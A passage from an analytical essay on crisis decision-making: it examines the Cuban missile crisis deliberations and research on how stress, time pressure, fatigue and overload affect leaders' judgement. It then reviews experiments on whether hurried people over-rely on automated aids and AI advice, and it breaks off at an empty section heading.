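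By the end, it looked as if that might happen. Miller Center's *Get Them Out Ourselves* (2023) records Kennedy telling his advisers on 26 October that the blockade would not remove the missiles and that they would have to either trade them away or go in and get them. The next day a surface-to-air missile shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot. The chiefs recommended a major air strike on Monday 29 October and an invasion seven days later, unless the Soviets disabled the missiles at once. McNamara, who had leaned towards the blockade nine days earlier, now said invasion had become "almost inevitable", according to the JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Eighth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962). That evening Kennedy called up 24 air reserve squadrons.

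LeMay never changed his mind. The Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 28* records that at nine o'clock that day he was asking the other chiefs to go with him to see the president. The chance that extra time would change his choice was close to zero throughout.

The days after 22 October therefore had a different value from the days before. Kennedy and most of his advisers had time to change their minds in the first week, while the second week gave Khrushchev time to change his. By then, further discussion had brought many of the Americans back towards an attack. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who had argued for a strike, still maintained in 1969 that only remarkable luck had let Kennedy get the missiles out without one. He may have been right, but a strike would also have needed luck, probably more of it, given the warheads that neither he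 nor Kennedy knew about.

### How much credit the group deserves

The usual account of the crisis, in which able advisers reason their way to a wise decision, comes partly from people who were there. In *Thirteen Days* (Kennedy 1969), Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, recalls passing a note during the early talk of an air strike that read, "I now know how Tojo felt when he was planning Pearl Harbor." On the recording of the evening of 16 October, he asks whether it might be better to fight and "get it over with", and whether the United States could find a pretext ("sink the Maine again or something"). He may well have written the note, and by 21 October he did oppose a strike as "a Pearl Harbor type of attack". But the recording makes it hard to see him as an opponent of force from the start.

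*The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Welch and Blight, 1987) found similar problems with Robert Kennedy's account of 27 October. Khrushchev had sent two letters. In the first, he suggested removing the missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba, and in the second he also demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. Robert Kennedy took credit for the idea of answering only the first letter, but in the transcript Bundy and others raise it before he does.

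Welch and Blight also show how much happened outside ExComm. President Kennedy was willing to trade the missiles in Turkey, though most of his advisers were not. Taylor told the chiefs that the president seemed to be the only one in favour, according to the Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 27*. Kennedy sent his brother to tell the Soviet ambassador privately that the missiles in Turkey would soon be gone. Some members of ExComm never learned of that meeting. Kennedy also had Rusk prepare a statement proposing a public trade, which the head of the United Nations could issue if Kennedy needed it. Rusk revealed this only in 1987, and by his account just three people had known, so the story rests largely on his memory.

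On this evidence, the final settlement owed more to Kennedy and private diplomacy than to group discussion. If Kennedy had followed the majority on 27 October, a longer debate could have made war more likely. The group still helped, because Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, correctly argued that Khrushchev might settle without a public trade and persuaded a reluctant Kennedy.

Some historians also doubt that the group shaped the earlier decision. According to an article in the History News Network, Kennedy met the chiefs on 19 October to tell them he had chosen a blockade, not to consult them. He was certainly leaning towards a blockade, but he asked for their views, on the 20th let his advisers argue again about a strike, and on the 21st was still asking people whether to launch one the next morning.

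Kennedy wanted an air strike on Tuesday, and by Thursday night he preferred a blockade. Who or what changed his mind is disputed, but he needed more than the first day to change it, so the time mattered even if ExComm did not influence him.

### Whether better decision-making leads to better outcomes

One crisis cannot separate good decision-making from good luck. Gregory Herek, Irving Janis and Paul Huth (1987) compared a larger number in *Decision Making during International Crises*. They took 19 crises since the Second World War that involved the United States and used published accounts to look for seven faults in how each administration reached its decisions:

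- overlooking important alternatives
- overlooking important objectives
- failing to examine the major costs and risks of the preferred choice
- searching poorly for information
- treating the available information selectively
- failing to reconsider options it had rejected
- failing to work out how to carry out the decision and what to do if it went wrong

Outside experts separately rated how each crisis had ended, both for American interests and for the level of international conflict. Crises with more faults tended to end worse on both measures, with correlations of a little over 0.6. That is a strong relationship for research of this kind, but with only 19 cases, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8.

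A more basic problem is that the coding relies on histories and memoirs by people who knew how each crisis had ended, and success makes the discussions before it look wise. Some crises may also be easier than others, so leaders both handle them more carefully and come out of them with less harm.

Herek and colleagues rated the missile crisis among the well-handled cases. David Welch challenged this in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered* (1989), arguing that newly available evidence revealed serious faults in the decision process. Herek and colleagues replied the same year that his reassessment contained major errors, and they stood by their rating.

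The recordings partly support each side. ExComm did compare several options, seek new information and return to ideas it had set aside. But George points out that after a week of planning, ExComm still had not worked out how a blockade would get rid of missiles already in Cuba, which comes close to the last fault on the list. Whether that counts as a failure depends on how strictly the coder reads the criterion. Changing the rating of one case in 19 would probably weaken the overall result without removing it. But most of the other crises have no comparable recordings, so errors in their ratings would be harder to find.

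None of the seven faults is about speed, so the study supports careful decision-making, and longer deliberation only where care takes more time. Long deliberation can still be careless. American officials spent about a year preparing the Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba, which collapsed within three days in April 1961, and the crisis of July 1914 lasted more than a month before it ended in a world war.

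Some of the faults take little time to correct. On the first evening of the missile crisis, McNamara added a blockade to the options and pointed out that nobody had thought through the consequences of a strike, all in a few sentences. Getting new photographs, however, took days. A president with fifteen minutes can still ask for another option and ask what would happen after the recommended one, but will have to decide with the information already available.

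## Allowing for what stress and haste do to judgement

Even a leader who has time to ask for another option may feel too rushed or frightened to think of asking. Psychologists and historians have studied decisions made in that condition for decades, mostly with no machine involved. Much of this research treats stress as one thing, but a crisis can strain a leader in several ways. *Threat* is the prospect of serious harm, and *time pressure* is the feeling of having too little time. *Fatigue* comes from long hours and short nights, and *overload* comes from more information than the leader and staff can absorb. These strains often occur together but need different remedies, since sleep relieves fatigue but does not extend a deadline.

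*Impact of a Search Engine on Clinical Decisions*, the plan for an experiment on medical decisions, distinguishes a time constraint, which exists whenever there is a deadline, from time pressure, which arises only if the deadline makes somebody feel stressed. A leader used to deciding quickly may feel little pressure with an hour to go, while a self-imposed deadline can feel as pressing as one set by physical events.

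### Janis and Mann on panic

The best-known account of how a deadline can spoil a decision is in *Decision Making*, a 1977 book by the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann. They argue that when every choice looks dangerous, people's response depends on whether they hope to find a better way out and whether they think they have time to look for one. People with both hope and time become vigilant, looking for information and weighing it fairly. People without hope avoid the problem by putting the decision off or, if they can't, by talking up the least bad option until the choice seems easy.

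*Hypervigilance* sets in when people believe a way out exists but they are running out of time to find it. They search frantically and jump back and forth between alternatives. *The Impact of Crisis-Induced Stress on Decision Making* (George, 1986) quotes Janis's description of how such a person then "impulsively seizes on a hastily contrived solution that seems to promise immediate relief".

The evidence for this theory is thinner than its fame suggests. The theory implies that people think most carefully under moderate stress, and George reports that experiments generally find that performance rises with stress up to a point and then falls. But he adds that this point differs between people, between tasks, and even between one person's attempts at the same task. A theory that allows this much variation is hard to refute, and a leader's staff can't use it to work out how much pressure the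 leader can stand.

Tait (1986), in *Strategic Organizational Decisions and Stress*, tested the theory by surveying executives from 263 manufacturing companies, asking most of them about opening or expanding a plant. Of four measures of careful thinking, only the number of alternatives considered followed the curve, and only weakly. Such decisions rarely cause panic, so this result counts against the curve more than against hypervigilance. *Understanding the impact of emotional stress on crisis decision making* argues that the theory is circular, because Janis and Mann trace stress to deliberating and then use stress to explain why the deliberation goes wrong.

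### Threat without a deadline

In 1987 the psychologist Giora Keinan tested whether people under threat choose before they have looked at all the alternatives. Keinan gave 101 undergraduates, aged 20 to 40, problems to solve on a computer with no time limit, and tracked how they went through the possible answers. Some were threatened with electric shocks they could control, some with shocks they could not control, and the rest were not threatened.

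Both threatened groups were more likely to answer before considering every alternative, and they went through the alternatives less systematically. Whether they could control the threat made no difference. How people scanned the alternatives also correlated with how many problems they solved correctly, though this doesn't show that one caused the other.

Keinan's students had as long as they liked, so a short deadline cannot explain why they stopped early. A frightened leader might therefore not use extra time to look further, and staff may have to point out the neglected options. The leader's task is also harder in one respect, because a leader has to think of some of the options, while the students were given all the possible answers.

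Other experiments suggest that the average effect of stress is small. *Decision making under stress* (Starcke and Brand, 2012) reviewed studies published from 1985 to October 2011 and concluded that stress affects decisions, but that whether it helps or harms depends on the task. In 2016, Starcke and Brand pooled 32 sets of data on 1,829 people who had made choices under uncertainty, with or without first being stressed. Stress made the choices worse or riskier by 0.17 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen stressed person would choose worse than a randomly chosen unstressed person about 55 times in 100, compared with 50 if stress had no effect. The effect was larger, 0.26, in tasks where taking risks was disadvantageous, and practically zero in the others. Purely physical stressors, such as cold water, had no clear effect.

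Stress can also make people more cautious, as it did in *Making decisions immediately post-stress*, a 2025 experiment. One possible reason is that the safe choice was easier to judge, because it paid out for certain while the risky lotteries offered a 10, 25 or 50 per cent chance of winning. Stress may push people towards whatever takes the least effort to judge. That fits with *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (2016), a meta-analysis which found that stress impairs working memory and the ability to switch between ways of thinking. Comparing three courses of action relies heavily on both.

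The same situation does not threaten everyone equally. *Decisions Under Distress* distinguishes people who find a situation demanding but believe they can cope from people who feel it exceeds their resources. The two groups have different physical reactions. Most heads of government have had long practice at coping. George cites detailed studies of international crises in which the quality of decisions held up or even improved, but the researchers could not measure the leaders' stress, so it may have been only moderate.

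### Haste, fatigue and overload

In *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making* (2026), eye-tracking showed that hurried participants searched through less information. They were also more affected by how a choice was worded. A raid that will save 30 of 90 hostages sounds better than one in which 60 will die, although the result is the same. Time pressure strengthened participants' tendency to play safe when options were worded as gains and to gamble when they were worded as losses. Even with two minutes left, staff can at least describe each option to the leader both ways, in lives saved and in lives lost.

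Earlier experiments found that hurried people consider fewer features of each option and give more weight to the bad ones. *The Effect of Time Pressure on Risky Financial Decisions* also notes this attention to negative information, but describes the findings on risk-taking as mixed. Staff should therefore not assume that haste will make a leader either rash or timid.

Fatigue matters more in long crises. *Examining the Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Decision-Making*, a 2025 review, found that 16 of 25 articles linked lost sleep to worse decisions. In two of the studies, several nights of short sleep did more harm than one night without sleep. One of these found that people became worse at combining information from several sources, which is much of what leaders do in briefings. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Sleep deprivation alters utilization of negative feedback in risky decision-making*,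 kept 37 male students awake for 36 hours. The students took more risks and learned less from bad results, though they still learned from good ones, and the changes often appeared after only 15 or 20 hours. If tired leaders react in the same way, they may persist with a failing policy because they learn less from its failures.

The Cuban missile crisis lasted long enough for fatigue to affect judgement. Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen later wrote of "how brutally physical and mental fatigue can numb the good sense". An unnamed official told George in 1984 that two important members of the advisory group had become so passive that others took over their duties. George attributes their passivity to stress in general, so fatigue may have been only part of the cause. Colleagues can cover for someone who has visibly stopped functioning, but they are less likely to notice when someone who still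 talks fluently has stopped taking in bad news. More time to deliberate can also make fatigue worse, so a staff that gains two extra days for its leader should use part of them for sleep.

Overload is the hardest of these strains to measure, and nobody has established how many messages are too many. George notes that organisations under stress often search more widely for information, but that too much can leave them unable to adapt. Summaries written by an aide or an AI system reduce the volume, but the leader then depends on that aide or system to choose what to leave out.

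### Holsti's count of the messages of 1914

Holsti (1965), in *The 1914 Case*, looked for the effects of stress in leaders' own words. He used published collections of messages that senior officials in Austria-Hungary, Britain, France, Germany and Russia wrote between 27 June and 4 August 1914, as Europe moved towards war. Coders recorded how often the writers treated time as a factor in their decisions, whether the writers were concerned with the near or the distant future, and which choices they thought were open to themselves, their allies and their enemies. Holsti divided the messages into twelve periods of roughly equal volume and compared the periods before 29 July with those in the final week.

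As the crisis worsened, the leaders mentioned time pressure more often and thought more about immediate than about long-range consequences. The flow of messages grew enormously, and the leaders often disregarded information that did not fit their expectations or preferences. They saw few choices for themselves and many for their opponents. Kaiser Wilhelm, for instance, told the Tsar that he, the Tsar, could still avert the disaster.

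The counting seems reliable, since the coders' agreement was 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The counts are harder to interpret, because officials who write that they have no choice may be trying to shift the blame. Holsti considered this and found that private documents did not differ much from the rest. But the collections appeared after the war, while its causes were still in dispute, and none came from Serbia.

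A bigger problem is that leaders did have less time and fewer choices in the final week. Somebody who mentions a deadline more often as it approaches may be describing the situation accurately. The strongest evidence of misjudgement is therefore in one of Holsti's footnotes. No power in 1914 could cripple another with one sudden blow, but leaders increasingly believed that their enemies could and would, so they thought they had less time than they did.

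Jervis (1967), in *The Costs of the Scientific Study of Politics*, criticised the group of Stanford studies that includes Holsti's. Herwig, in *Military Doomsday Machine*, explains the decisions differently, arguing that small groups of men in each capital deliberately chose war for reasons of power. If so, the stress in their messages may be more a result of carrying out that policy than a cause of it.

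Crises need not all distort leaders' views in the same way. In *Asymmetrical Perceptions of Power in Crises*, Winter (2003) found that British and German newspapers and documents in 1914 exaggerated the language of power when reporting the other side's statements and toned it down when reporting their own. Winter contrasts this with coverage of the Cuban missile crisis, which ended peacefully. The comparison suggests that danger alone does not produce this distortion, though two crises cannot show that the distortion helped to cause the war.

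### Commanders who decide in seconds

Gary Klein's work gives good reason to doubt the assumption, made in much of this research, that people who consider fewer options decide worse. In the 1980s, Klein and two colleagues studied fire commanders, who must often act before they can list their options. The researchers expected the commanders to compare two options. Kahneman and Klein report in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that the commanders usually thought of only one, and that it was all they needed.

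A fire commander recognises the kind of fire from experience, a plausible action comes to mind, and the commander imagines carrying it out. If it would work, the crew does it, and if it has a flaw, the commander changes it or, failing that, moves on to the next most plausible action. Klein called this a *recognition-primed decision*. Researchers have since found the same pattern in other fields, including military command and the management of offshore oil installations.

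Experts can be very good at making quick judgements by recognising patterns. Strong chess players know an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which let them see a good move without calculating every reply. Nurses in intensive care units could tell that newborn babies were developing dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, though they could not at first explain how. Comparing options at length may waste time that such experts need for acting.

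Klein's findings are compatible with Keinan's. Keinan's problems had correct answers, which a student who stopped too soon could miss. A fire commander needs an action that works, which need not be the best one. The commander also checks the idea by imagining what would happen, which the panicking decision-maker in Janis's account does not do. To judge whether a leader is deciding badly, staff should therefore ask what the leader expects to happen next, as well as how many options the leader considered.

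Daniel Kahneman, who spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, agreed with Klein that it should be trusted only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for visible signs to predict what will happen, and the person must have had the chance to learn those signs through practice and prompt feedback. Confidence does not make up for the lack of either. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman felt sure he could tell which candidates would make good officers, and he still felt sure after the training school's results showed that his assessments were almost worthless.

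Heads of government meet these conditions in some of their work. Many have spent decades judging rivals, allies and voters, and have found out fairly quickly when they were wrong, so their sense that a coalition partner is bluffing may deserve respect. They do not meet the conditions in nuclear crises. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* contrasts leaders in nuclear confrontations, who have very few past cases to learn from, with weather forecasters, who make frequent predictions and soon learn how they turned out.

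Officers are somewhere in between. They can practise on simulated attacks, and Kahneman and Klein count virtual experience as part of a fire commander's training. But officers can learn from a simulator only the signs that its designers put into it. Expertise can also fail outright. In 1988 the crew of the *USS Vincennes*, one of the US Navy's most advanced warships, shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake, and the Navy responded with a research programme on decisions under stress.

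### What to expect of a hurried leader

A staff should expect a hurried leader to consider fewer options. The experiments on threat and on time pressure both suggest this, as does Klein's work, although he thinks considering fewer options does little harm if the first idea comes from long experience. A president in a first nuclear crisis has no such experience, so the first idea is more likely to come from an adviser, a historical analogy or an AI system.

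The leader will probably think less about the long term too, but the evidence is mixed. Holsti found this effect in the 1914 crisis, and George lists it among the effects of acute stress. However, a meta-analysis by Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues (2024), *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting*, found that stress did not make people more inclined to take a small sum now over a larger one later. Perhaps leaders under stress care about next year as much as ever but do not think of it unless somebody brings it up. If so, asking where each option would leave the country in a month could help, and takes only a few seconds.

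A hurried leader will probably also place more value on a single clear recommendation, because it spares them the work of comparing options and gives a panicking leader a quick way out. But this is an inference, since none of these experiments measured how much people wanted a recommendation. Hurried people also give more weight to bad points, so a leader might instead reject the advice at the first flaw.

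An experiment could test the inference that short deadlines make officials prefer a single recommendation. Officials would face the same crisis and choose between one recommendation and a comparison of three options. Some would have ten minutes and others a day, with the danger, sleep and volume of information held constant. The two documents should take equally long to read, because otherwise hurried officials might pick the recommendation only because they could finish it in time. If they chose it no more often than the others, the inference would be wrong.

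## Predicting whether haste makes people follow the machine: the experiments

Hurried people consider fewer options, but most of the experiments behind that finding gave them no machine to consult. *Does time constraint on users negate the efficacy of decision support systems?* (2001) was an early study of whether a computer's advice still helps when time is limited. Results since then seem to contradict one another, partly because some researchers measured how often people agreed with the machine, others how often people caught its mistakes, and others how often the final answer was right.

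These measures can diverge widely, as an invented example shows. A system advises an analyst on 100 yes-or-no questions and is wrong about 20 of them. With plenty of time, the analyst accepts 70 of the 80 right answers and 8 of the 20 wrong ones. In a hurry, the analyst accepts 62 of the right answers and 16 of the wrong ones. The analyst agrees with the system 78 times in both cases, so a researcher who counted only agreement would report that haste made no difference. But the hurried analyst accepts twice as many wrong answers, and the analyst's accuracy falls from 82 to 66 per cent.

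### How often hurried people agree with the machine

Some of the early evidence comes from *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009), in which people used an automated aid to detect targets in simulated drone footage. The researchers varied the aid's reliability and how long people had to evaluate its recommendations. Participants with less time depended on the aid more. Their results improved if the aid was highly reliable and got worse if it was not.

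Rice and colleagues thought haste might be useful because it could stop people from ignoring good automation. The title of a 2008 conference paper, *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure*, already referred to such a benefit. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013) recounts earlier findings that people with enough time tended to overrule a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone, while hurried people complied and did at least as well as the aid. But its own experiment found that haste helped mainly when the target was hard to find. Using haste this way also requires knowing that the aid is reliable, which is difficult to establish for a system that advises on events as rare as nuclear crises.

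*Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, used a task closer to military staff work. Sixteen people, mostly students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, matched missiles on ships to a list of missions. They could do this by hand or call up a computer-generated plan, which obeyed the fixed rules but was usually not the best possible. In the relaxed version they had five minutes. In the hurried version, new orders reversed the priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to plan again. The odds of participants using the computer were about twice as high in the hurried version, though the data are compatible with anything from 1.2 to 3.4 times. The quality of the plans did not differ significantly.

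People can call up the computer's plan without deferring to it. The best plan made under time pressure came from a participant who trusted the computer, called up its solution and then improved it by reassigning a pair of missiles. Several others said afterwards that they should have used the computer but had been under too much pressure to think clearly. The new orders also make the result harder to interpret, because people whose plan has just become useless have a reason to ask for another one even when they have plenty of time.

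Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, found by contrast that people were more likely to follow an AI's suggestion when they had longer to weigh it. Participants solved spatial puzzles or estimated quantities on their own, saw the AI's suggestion, then gave a final answer. The researchers set separate time limits for the first answer and for weighing the suggestion. The effect of the time allowed for the first answer depended on the task. Participants generally stuck to their first answers, so they seem to have needed time to be persuaded. If so, a short deadline would make people less likely to follow an AI's advice, whether good or bad.

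In most of this research, the deadlines are seconds or a few minutes away. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, gave people hours. Forty experienced freelance programmers built small web applications with whatever AI tools they liked, half of them in one hour and half in four. The researchers recorded their screens and keystrokes, and a language model then estimated how many steps an average person would have needed without AI. From this they calculated the share of the steps that the AI had saved:

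offloading score = (steps without AI − steps observed) / steps without AI

A programmer who took 60 steps to do a job that would otherwise have taken 100 would score 0.4. The average score was 0.31 with four hours and 0.45 with one hour. With one hour, programmers also used the AI's output with little or no change in 26 per cent of their interactions with it, compared with 12 per cent with four hours, and they rejected it less often.

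This is weaker evidence about haste than it appears, because Padmakumar and colleagues were testing their score. They assumed that time pressure increases reliance and treated the difference as a sign that the score worked. The share of the code that came from the AI was also higher with the shorter deadline, at 15 per cent with one hour and 5 per cent with four, but that gap could have been chance. Still, the figures on unchanged output suggest that haste can affect how people use AI even when the deadline is an hour away, which is closer to the time a leader has in most crises.

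Few of these experiments involved professionals doing their own work. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, recruited 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years' experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate shown. For half the images, a countdown gave them ten seconds. Their average reliance on the AI, on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting its estimate), was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) gives almost the same figures, 0.49 and 0.55, but seems to use the same experiment, so it does not confirm the result independently.

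The scale resembles the weight of advice but ignores direction, so any difference between an expert's two estimates counts as some degree of reliance. Experts who look at an image again after two weeks will often change their estimates a little without any help, perhaps more in a hurry. Rosbach and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that allows for direction. In that model, the weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48 under the countdown, while the weight on the expert's own fell from 0.57 to 0.50. The increase is therefore probably real but small. If the expert's estimate is 30 per cent and the AI's is 50, the change in weights raises the final answer by about 1.4 percentage points.

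### Whether they catch its mistakes

Following a machine more often does harm only when the machine is wrong, so some researchers looked at how hurried people handle bad advice. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft asked people to assign uninhabited vehicles to missions by accepting or rejecting a computer's advice, with either 25 or 12 seconds per decision. People used the advice less accurately when they had 12 seconds. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) describe this result as a fall in the rate at which people detected the system's errors.

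Tatasciore and Loft also tested whether greater transparency, meaning more information about the basis for the advice, would reduce the harm done by the shorter deadline. It did not, although it made people's use of the advice more accurate and increased their trust in it. An explanation takes time to read, and hurried people may not be able to use it properly. A leader's staff should therefore not count on a good explanation to make up for a short deadline.

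The most detailed experiment on wrong advice is in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2023). In it, 316 online volunteers played doctors treating sick aliens. They had to work out the right medicine for each alien from its symptoms and its own set of rules. The AI recommended the best medicine in 60 per cent of cases, an acceptable but inferior one in 20 per cent, and a wrong one in 20 per cent. Some volunteers saw a timer with a recommended limit of one minute per alien. It turned red when the minute was up, but they could keep working.

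Volunteers who saw the AI's recommendation together with the puzzle followed 41 per cent of its wrong or inferior recommendations without timers and 59 per cent with them. This is the largest increase in any of these experiments. Some of the increase may have been reasonable, because an inferior medicine still worked and a doctor with a queue of patients might sensibly settle for it.

The volunteers also had good reason to trust the AI more when they were hurried. Those who worked alone scored 66 per cent untimed but only 51 per cent timed, while the AI alone scored 70 per cent in both conditions. The AI's lead over an unaided person grew from 4 points to 19. Volunteers who saw the AI's recommendation with the puzzle dropped only from 77 to 74 per cent when timed. They followed more of the AI's mistakes but still did much better than they would have alone. A leader in the same circumstances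 would be right to rely more on an AI system, but only if its past accuracy applied to the case at hand.

In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timers on and off in five-minute blocks. With the timers on, the rate at which people followed wrong or inferior advice rose only from 51 to 56 per cent, which could have been chance. People who had worked with timers kept up the same pace after they were switched off, so the comparison probably understated the effect of haste. If leaders behave the same way, a morning of snap decisions could make them rush a decision in the afternoon, even when they have plenty of time.

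A common type of DNA test needs tissue with at least 25 per cent tumour cells, so an estimate on the wrong side of that line can lead to a misleading result. To find clear mistakes, Rosbach and colleagues counted how often an expert who had been on the right side alone then followed the AI to the wrong side. This happened in 19 of 280 estimates without the countdown and 19 of 280 with it, about 7 per cent each time.

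The mistakes were larger under the countdown, however, averaging 28 percentage points from the truth compared with 19 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that haste made automation bias more severe but no more frequent. Both parts of that conclusion are uncertain. With only 19 cases in each condition and errors that varied widely, the difference in size could easily be chance, and so few cases could also hide a moderate change in frequency.

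### Cognitive surrender under a 30-second limit

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, so that it replaces a person's own intuition and reasoning. They distinguish this from handing over a well-defined task while remaining in charge of the problem, as when someone uses a calculator to multiply. Cognitive surrender is close to deference, but a person can also defer after thinking hard about whether deference is warranted.

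Shaw and Nave tested people with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others.

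In their first study, 359 people worked without a time limit. Those with access to the chatbot opened it for just over half the puzzles, and then followed 93 per cent of its correct answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones. People without the chatbot solved 46 per cent of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71 per cent when it was right and 32 per cent when it was wrong. They were also 12 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although about half the chatbot's answers were wrong.

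The 80 per cent figure overstates the chatbot's influence. Many people would have given the same wrong answers anyway, since more than half the answers given without the chatbot were wrong. The drop in accuracy from 46 to 32 per cent is a better measure of the harm. Some people who followed the chatbot may also have read its reasoning and found it convincing.

The second study added a deadline of 30 seconds per puzzle for 228 of its 485 participants. The rest had as long as they liked. Everyone also had to solve one puzzle without the chatbot.

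| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the chatbot | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed its wrong answers after opening it | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Followed its correct answers after opening it | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Solved the puzzle without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |

Shaw and Nave had expected the deadline to increase reliance on the AI, but it did not. Hurried participants opened the chatbot slightly less often and followed its wrong answers about as often as the others did. They were, however, worse at solving puzzles alone. Among participants who used the chatbot at least twice, those with the time limit got 12 per cent of puzzles right when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 20 per cent for those without it. Since they followed the wrong answers no more often, haste probably made the answers they worked out for themselves less accurate.

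People may have used correct answers less often because they ran out of time. Opening a chatbot, asking it a question, reading the reply and entering an answer can take most of 30 seconds. Shaw and Nave marked unanswered puzzles as wrong. If they also counted them as cases in which people had not followed the chatbot, running out of time would have lowered the rates at which people followed both correct and wrong answers. People who finished could then have followed wrong answers more often even though the overall rate held steady. The difference between the two rates was not statistically significant, so this is only a possibility.

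A third study makes it less likely that people accept a chatbot's wrong answers simply because they can't do better. Participants who earned money for right answers and learned immediately whether each answer was correct rejected 42 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, while the others rejected 20 per cent. Leaders in a crisis have a lot at stake, but they seldom learn within seconds whether their last decision was right.

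### Final accuracy and the order of advice

Whether people see the advice before or after they examine the problem makes a large difference under time pressure. *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020) reports experiments in which participants screened X-ray images of luggage, with either 9 or 4.5 seconds for each image. Some worked alone, and others had advice from a more or a less reliable system. In the first experiment, the advice came before participants inspected the image, and haste made their decisions worse whether they had the system or not. In the second, the advice came after they had inspected it, and haste worsened only the decisions of those who worked alone.

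Later papers describe this result in different ways. Rosbach and colleagues cite it as a case of people relying less on automation when time was short, while Salatino and colleagues emphasise that participants agreed with many of the system's wrong recommendations. Rieger and Manzey's own conclusion, which does not depend on either reading, is that a system can protect hurried people's accuracy, but only if they look for themselves first. Even then, people and the system together mostly did worse than the system alone.

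In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey also tracked how people search. Participants looked for letters hidden in a simulated medical image and had to move the mouse over a part of the image to examine it, so the experiment measured their checking directly. They checked less when they were hurried and also when they had a highly reliable system to help them. Haste reduced the accuracy of people working alone but not of those with the system. With a less reliable system, the missing checks would presumably have led to more errors.

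Swaroop and colleagues compared the two orders directly. Among volunteers who saw the AI's recommendation at the start, timers raised the share of its wrong or inferior suggestions that they followed from 41 to 59 per cent. Among those who chose a medicine first and saw the recommendation afterwards, the share rose less, from 36 to 44 per cent. Under time pressure, the volunteers who chose first took 55 seconds for each alien, compared with 41 for the others, and the two groups' overall accuracy was nearly the same. The extra time mainly helped people who tended to follow the AI's mistakes, when they faced hard puzzles. In a part of the experiment that mixed both orders, such people scored 55 per cent on hard puzzles when the recommendation came first and 70 per cent when it came second.

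Anchoring may explain why the order matters. People often start from the first answer they meet and adjust it until it seems good enough. Hurried people stop adjusting sooner, so they stay closer to whichever answer came first, the machine's or their own. This would also explain Cao and colleagues' finding, since their participants had already answered when the AI's suggestion appeared. Swaroop and colleagues cite an experiment by Rastogi and others in which people with more time were better able to move away from an AI's suggestion and use their own knowledge.

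In an undergraduate thesis, *The Effects of Making Independent Judgements and Time Pressure on Human Use*, Hua (2023) had 56 people judge whether two photographs showed the same person. They saw each pair for 2, 5 or 10 seconds, answered, and then saw a facial recognition system's answer before answering again. Even after judging for themselves, they often followed the system when it was wrong. Time pressure had no significant effect on their overall performance, but it made them more likely to mistake two different people for the same person, the error that would let an impostor through passport control.

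Hua and two colleagues later published *Time pressure increases automation reliance in a face matching task* (2025). The title's claim is compatible with the thesis, because people can rely more on an accurate system without becoming less accurate themselves. Studies of advice on face matching also give reason not to treat the order as a universal rule. Kokje et al. (2026) conclude that no single way of presenting the advice is best for every use. An expert who has worked hard on a first answer may pay too little attention when a machine finds a real mistake in it.

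### Feeling less responsible

Salatino and colleagues' experiment looks especially relevant because its participants came from a military academy. The 36 cadets and officers in Brussels acted as drone operators and decided whether to attack a group of enemies. The right choice was clear in some scenarios, but in others an attack could harm civilians or infrastructure, while holding back could endanger allied troops. Participants had 15 seconds in some rounds and 4 in others. In half the experiment, an AI gave a recommendation before they made their final decision. After each decision, they rated how responsible they felt on a scale from −100 to 100.

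With the AI, the average responsibility rating fell from 75 to 69. With the shorter deadline, it fell from 73 to 71, and a little further in the morally difficult scenarios. These changes are small on a 200-point scale. The effect of haste was measured across rounds with and without AI, so people passing responsibility to the machine cannot fully explain it. Someone with four seconds to decide may feel less responsible simply because they had little time to think.

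Salatino and colleagues had predicted that hurried participants would rely more on the AI, but they did not report how often participants agreed with it. They did report how often participants attacked, which only the type of scenario significantly affected. People attacked in 96 per cent of the scenarios that clearly called for it, 60 per cent of the difficult ones and 2 per cent of those that clearly ruled it out. The experiment therefore supports a modest claim about how people feel, but does not show whether haste made them follow the machine. If real commanders feel the same way, it could matter later, when they have to justify an order or decide whether to repeat it.

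### Why the results conflict

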